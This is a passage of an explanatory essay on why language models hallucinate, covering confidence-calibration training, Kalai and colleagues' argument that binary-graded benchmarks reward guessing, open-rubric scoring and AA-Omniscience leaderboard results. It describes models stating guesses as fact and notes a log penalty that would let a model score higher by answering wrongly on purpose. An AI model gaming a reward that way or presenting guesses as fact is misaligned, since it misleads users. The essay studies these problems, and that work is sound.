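Post-training has thus damaged a kind of calibration that a factual model could keep. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) show in *Beyond Binary Rewards* that this damage is avoidable. They trained a model to state its confidence along with each answer. The reward was 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus the squared difference between that number and the stated confidence. If an answer has probability p of being correct, the model maximizes its expected reward by stating p, which earns p² on average. An answer that is 80 percent likely to be correct then earns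 0.64 on average, and one that is 30 percent likely earns 0.09, so the reward favors the answer more likely to be correct.

Not every penalty has this property. With a logarithmic penalty instead of the squared one, an answer with an even chance of being correct earns −0.19 on average, while an answer that is certain to be wrong earns 0 if the model gives it 0 percent confidence. The model would therefore score higher by giving a wrong answer on purpose. *Scaling with Confidence* (2026) raises a similar concern about earlier methods that reward calibration without giving enough weight to correctness.

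Damani and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter base model Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. In two-thirds of the cases, they had removed one or both of the relevant paragraphs. They compared their method with reinforcement learning that rewards only correct answers:

| | Rewarding correctness only | Rewarding correctness and accurate confidence |
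|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 63.0% | 62.1% |
| Calibration error | 0.37 | 0.03 |
| Accuracy on six other datasets | 53.9% | 56.2% |
| Calibration error on six other datasets | 0.46 | 0.21 |

Calibration error here is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy. The untrained base model scored 0.40 on the six other datasets. This doesn't directly contradict the finding that base models are well calibrated, because the two studies measured different things. Damani and colleagues asked the model to state its confidence as a number, whereas Nakkiran and colleagues sampled many answers and counted how often they agreed.

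The trained model still answered 38 percent of the questions wrongly. Its confidence was only a limited guide to which answers to withhold. Given one correct and one wrong answer, it was more confident in the correct one 69 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. Abstaining more often would therefore remove many correct answers along with the errors.

It is also unclear what a model learns when it learns to report its confidence. In *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) trained ten small models to predict, before answering a factual multiple-choice question, how likely they were to get it right. Before training, the models' stated confidence barely correlated with their accuracy (0.04). After training, the correlation was 0.73 on topics held out from training.

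On questions similar to the training questions, the predictions followed the models' actual accuracy. On less familiar topics, they instead followed consistency, or how strongly a model favoured one option over the others. Consistency is a good guide to accuracy as long as the favoured option is usually correct, but when a model reliably chose the same wrong option, its predicted accuracy was often far too high.

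Yax and colleagues tested only multiple-choice questions that the models answered without reasoning. If the pattern also holds for free text, such training should work well for the arbitrary facts in the theorem. A model that spreads its probability over 365 dates gives inconsistent answers, so it can learn to abstain. But a model that has learned one wrong date from its training text gives the same answer every time, and its confidence would be high on an unfamiliar topic.

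## Whether tests that reward guessing keep hallucination alive

Post-training could teach a model to abstain whenever it doesn't know an answer, yet assistants still make things up. Kalai and colleagues blame the tests that developers use to compare models. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Under binary grading, which gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for everything else, abstaining never earns the highest expected score.
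2. Most influential benchmarks use binary grading.
3. Developers choose their data, training methods and models by the scores on such benchmarks.
4. Models that guess therefore win out over models that abstain, and hallucination survives post-training.

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" compares language models to students who bluff in an exam because a blank answer earns nothing. Students learn after leaving school that making things up is embarrassing, but language models continue to be judged by such exams.

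### Nine benchmarks out of ten

Under binary grading, guessing provably scores more on average than abstaining. A model that doesn't know somebody's birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of a point if it names a date, and no chance if it says "I don't know". More generally, suppose a question has finitely many plausible answers and the grader accepts at least one of them. Whatever the model believes, it must give at least one of those answers a probability above zero of being correct, so it expects a higher score from giving that answer than from abstaining. Web search doesn't change this, because searches sometimes find nothing, and the model then still does better on average by guessing.

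The proof shows that binary grading gives a model a reason to guess. But binary grading alone gives the model no reason to hide that it is guessing, because a grader that checks only the date gives the same point to "September 10" and to "September 10, but I'm guessing". A guess that the model labels as a guess isn't a hallucination, because the model doesn't state it as fact.

To find out how common binary grading is, Kalai and colleagues examined four leaderboards in June 2025: the main leaderboard of HELM (a large collection of tests), the Open LLM Leaderboard, SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam. Nine of the ten benchmarks on these leaderboards give no credit for "I don't know". On SWE-bench, for example, a model must fix problems in real software, and a patch that doesn't work scores the same as an admission of failure. The exception is WildBench, in which a language model grades replies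 to real users on a ten-point scale. On that scale, "I don't know" would probably earn 3 or 4 points because it doesn't help the user, while a fair reply with some factual errors earns 5 or 6.

Most of the ten prominent benchmarks test reasoning, coding or the ability to follow instructions. A model could learn to guess on a multiple-choice physics question without learning to invent birthdays, so the argument also depends on the habit of guessing carrying over from one kind of question to another.

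### Two models on SimpleQA

SimpleQA is a test of 4,326 short factual questions. In their post on OpenAI's website, Kalai and colleagues use it to compare two OpenAI models, o4-mini and the newer GPT-5-mini (which the post calls GPT-5-thinking-mini). The last three rows of this table show what each model would score per 100 questions if a correct answer earned 1 point, an abstention earned 0, and a wrong answer lost 0, 1 or 3 points.

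| | GPT-5-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |
| Abstained | 52% | 1% |
| **Score with no penalty** | 22 | 24 |
| **Score with a penalty of 1** | −4 | −51 |
| **Score with a penalty of 3** | −56 | −201 |

Without a penalty for errors, o4-mini scores two points higher than the other model, although it gives almost three times as many wrong answers. A penalty of 0.05 per error would reverse the order. With a penalty of 1, both models would score below the 0 they would get by abstaining on every question.

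This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of guessing, because the two models may know different things. For the *Nature* paper, Kalai and colleagues ran both models again, with and without an instruction to make their best guess. Without the instruction, GPT-5-mini abstained on most questions, getting 16.0 percent right and 20.8 percent wrong. The instruction raised its accuracy to 21.8 percent and its error rate to 76.7 percent. Its accuracy was then higher than that of o4-mini, which got 20.2 percent right under the same instruction, so GPT-5-mini had trailed on the ordinary test because it abstained more, not because it knew less.

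### Stating the penalty in the question

Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention 0, and a wrong answer costs L points. An answer with probability p of being correct then earns p − (1 − p)L on average, which is positive only if p is greater than L/(1 + L). An examiner who wants models to answer only above a confidence threshold t should therefore set

L = t/(1 − t)

A threshold of 0.5 requires a penalty of 1, a threshold of 0.75 a penalty of 3, and a threshold of 0.9 a penalty of 9. The 2025 preprint by Kalai and colleagues misprints the penalty for 0.75 as 2, which corresponds to a threshold of two-thirds. The *Nature* paper has the correct figure.

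The examiner can create the same incentive by giving t points for abstaining and nothing for an error. If abstaining earns 0.75 points, a model should answer only when it is more than 75 percent likely to be right. The *Nature* paper mostly uses this version because it is easier to understand.

India's JEE entrance exam, earlier versions of the American SAT, and researchers who study hallucination have already used error penalties. Kalai and colleagues propose that AI benchmarks use **open rubric** questions, which include the rules for scoring errors and abstentions. The right penalty depends on the situation, since an invented acronym does less harm than an invented capacity limit for an elevator. If the examiner doesn't disclose the penalty, a model has to guess how cautious to be, and which model scores highest depends on the examiner's more or less arbitrary choice of penalty.

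If the question states the threshold, the best policy at every threshold is to answer when the chance of being right is above it and abstain otherwise. Kalai and colleagues call this **behavioral calibration**. (The sentence in the preprint that introduces the term mistakenly has the model abstain when its chance is above the threshold.) For example, a model that is 80 percent likely to be right should answer at a threshold of 0.75, where it would gain 0.2 points on average. It should abstain at a threshold of 0.9, where answering would lose it 1 point on average. The model never has to state its confidence as a number. An auditor can test it by asking the same questions at several thresholds and comparing the rates of right and wrong answers.

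Kalai and colleagues also want developers of existing benchmarks to adopt such scoring, instead of adding more hallucination tests. They contrast hallucination with the habit of starting replies with "Certainly". A single test can eliminate that habit, because dropping the word doesn't lower a model's scores on other benchmarks. But abstaining lowers its scores on nearly all of them, and one more hallucination test can't make up for that.

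The *Nature* paper acknowledges a drawback of open rubrics. Real users rarely say how confident they want a model to be before it answers, so a model could follow stated thresholds perfectly and still guess or abstain too often in ordinary conversation.

### The *Nature* experiment

Kalai and colleagues tested whether open rubrics would encourage developers to adopt a technique that reduces hallucination. They used all 4,326 SimpleQA questions and four models: Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. The technique has a model answer each question twice and judge whether the two answers agree. If they do, it gives the first answer. Otherwise, it answers "I don't know".

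The table shows the average score per question before and after adding this technique. "Hidden" means that the question didn't mention the scoring.

| | Hidden, no penalty | Hidden, penalty 1 | Stated, no penalty | Stated, penalty 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
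| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The error rate is the score with no penalty minus the score with a penalty of 1. With hidden scoring, the technique cut Gemini's error rate from 28 to 9 percent but lowered its accuracy by 10 points. All four models lost accuracy, so a developer who looks only at accuracy would reject the technique.

With an error penalty, all four models gain from the technique whether or not the question states the penalty, so the penalty alone is enough to favour abstention. Stating the scoring changes whether the technique helps only when errors carry no penalty, and in that case the experiment used a different technique. Abstaining is pointless without a penalty, so the model picked the better of its two answers instead. The gains of one or two points in that column show that a second attempt helps, not that abstaining no longer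 lowers accuracy.

Telling the models about the penalty made them more careful. With a penalty of 1 and no added technique, Grok 4 scored 0.02 when the question left out the penalty and 0.22 when the penalty was stated, and the other three models improved too. But they still weren't careful enough at stated penalties of 3 and 9, where all four scored below zero without the technique and would have done better never to answer. Kalai and colleagues found that in all but one of the cases tested, the models abstained more as the threshold rose.

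The experiment shows which scoring rule would reward a developer for adopting a cautious technique. It involved no training, so it can't show that developers would respond to new rules by building models that hallucinate less. It also used only a test of factual recall, although the proposal would change the scoring of other benchmarks too, such as SWE-bench.

### Does the scoring cause the guessing?

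The mathematical part of the argument is slight, and Kalai and colleagues call the proof "trivial" in the preprint. The argument depends almost entirely on whether benchmark scores shape how models behave. As evidence that they do, Kalai and colleagues point out that Google and OpenAI publish their models' results on many of the benchmarks in the review. This shows that the companies care about the scores, but not that they would have trained more cautious models under different scoring. OpenAI acknowledges in the post on its website that evaluations "do not directly cause hallucinations".

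OpenAI's own models don't fit the argument well. GPT-5-mini is less accurate on SimpleQA than the older o4-mini but makes about a third as many errors. OpenAI released it anyway, so a lower accuracy score doesn't always stop a company from reducing hallucination.

Binary grading influences a model more directly when it is the training reward. Reinforcement learning that rewards only correct answers teaches a model to guess for the same reason that a binary test favours guessing. Damani and colleagues compared two training rewards, and their results support the claim that a scoring rule can shape a model, but the comparison didn't involve a public leaderboard.

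Developers may also have commercial reasons to let models guess. If people prefer an assistant that always has an answer, new benchmarks won't remove that incentive. This preference could enter training through human ratings, and reward models do tend to score confident responses higher. But Kalai and colleagues cite studies in which training on human feedback reduced hallucination, so raters don't simply reward confidence.

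A model also can follow a confidence threshold only if it can tell how likely it is to be right. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong. The negative scores in the *Nature* experiment suggest that newer models have the same weakness. A developer could use an open rubric to expose this weakness, and use the same scoring as a training reward to correct it. But training may not remove it entirely, since the small models that Yax and colleagues trained were often still overconfident about errors they made consistently.

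### Error penalties on a current leaderboard

One benchmark that penalises errors already counts towards a widely used ranking. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), from the AI testing company Artificial Analysis, asks models 6,000 questions on subjects such as law, health and software engineering. The main score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so an error subtracts as much as a correct answer adds. At the launch in November 2025, only three models scored above zero, and the best scored 4.8 out of 100.

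The benchmark also reports a "hallucination rate", which is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model didn't answer correctly. It measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it lacks the right one, not how often its answers are wrong. At the launch, GPT-5 answered 39 percent of the questions correctly and had a hallucination rate of 81 percent, so it was wrong on 81 percent of the remaining 61 percent, or about half of all questions. By the same measure, the SimpleQA figures above give hallucination rates of 33 percent for GPT-5-mini and 99 percent for o4-mini.

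A model can have a low hallucination rate without knowing much, since a model that never answers has a rate of zero. In September 2026, MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* ranking, at 1 percent.

In October 2026 the company released a harder version without the questions that most models could answer. The 1 November results in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* repeat the pattern of the two OpenAI models, with much higher scores. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 68 percent, but a net score of 46, so it got about 22 percent of the questions wrong. Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest net score, 54, and a hallucination rate of 11 percent, or about 59 percent of the questions correct and 5 percent wrong. Claude ranks above Gemini under binary grading but falls below it once the penalty for an error exceeds about half a point.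 Another Google model, Gemini 4 Argon, had the lowest hallucination rate, 4 percent.

Google's models used to guess far more. VentureBeat reported that when Artificial Analysis introduced version 4 of its Intelligence Index, a ranking that combines several benchmarks, Google's two most accurate models had hallucination rates of 88 and 85 percent. The questions have changed since then, but that is unlikely to explain a fall to 11 and 4 percent. The fall shows that a developer can greatly reduce guessing while many benchmarks still reward it. It may also show that error penalties work, because version 4 of the index already counted the hallucination rate. The scores alone aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

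In version 4 of the index, the hallucination rate and accuracy on AA-Omniscience each made up 6.25 percent of the score. In version 5.0, the hallucination rate makes up 5 percent and accuracy 10 percent, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. Even with these weights, guessing on AA-Omniscience can lower a model's combined score. For a model with 50 percent accuracy and a 30 percent hallucination rate, one more answer raises the combined score only if it is more than about 59 percent likely to be correct.

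Artificial Analysis has also changed a benchmark of legal work so that a document with a serious hallucination earns no credit, even if it meets every other requirement. This rewards a model for leaving out doubtful details, but a model that declines the whole task presumably also earns nothing.

In 2026, Anthropic reported a "net score" for Claude Opus 4.6, with a penalty of 1. Kalai and colleagues consider this measure better than plain accuracy but not right for every use. Only some evaluations use such penalties so far. The Intelligence Index gives a 10 percent weight to HLE-Diamond, a revised version of Humanity's Last Exam, where a wrong answer scores no lower than an abstention.
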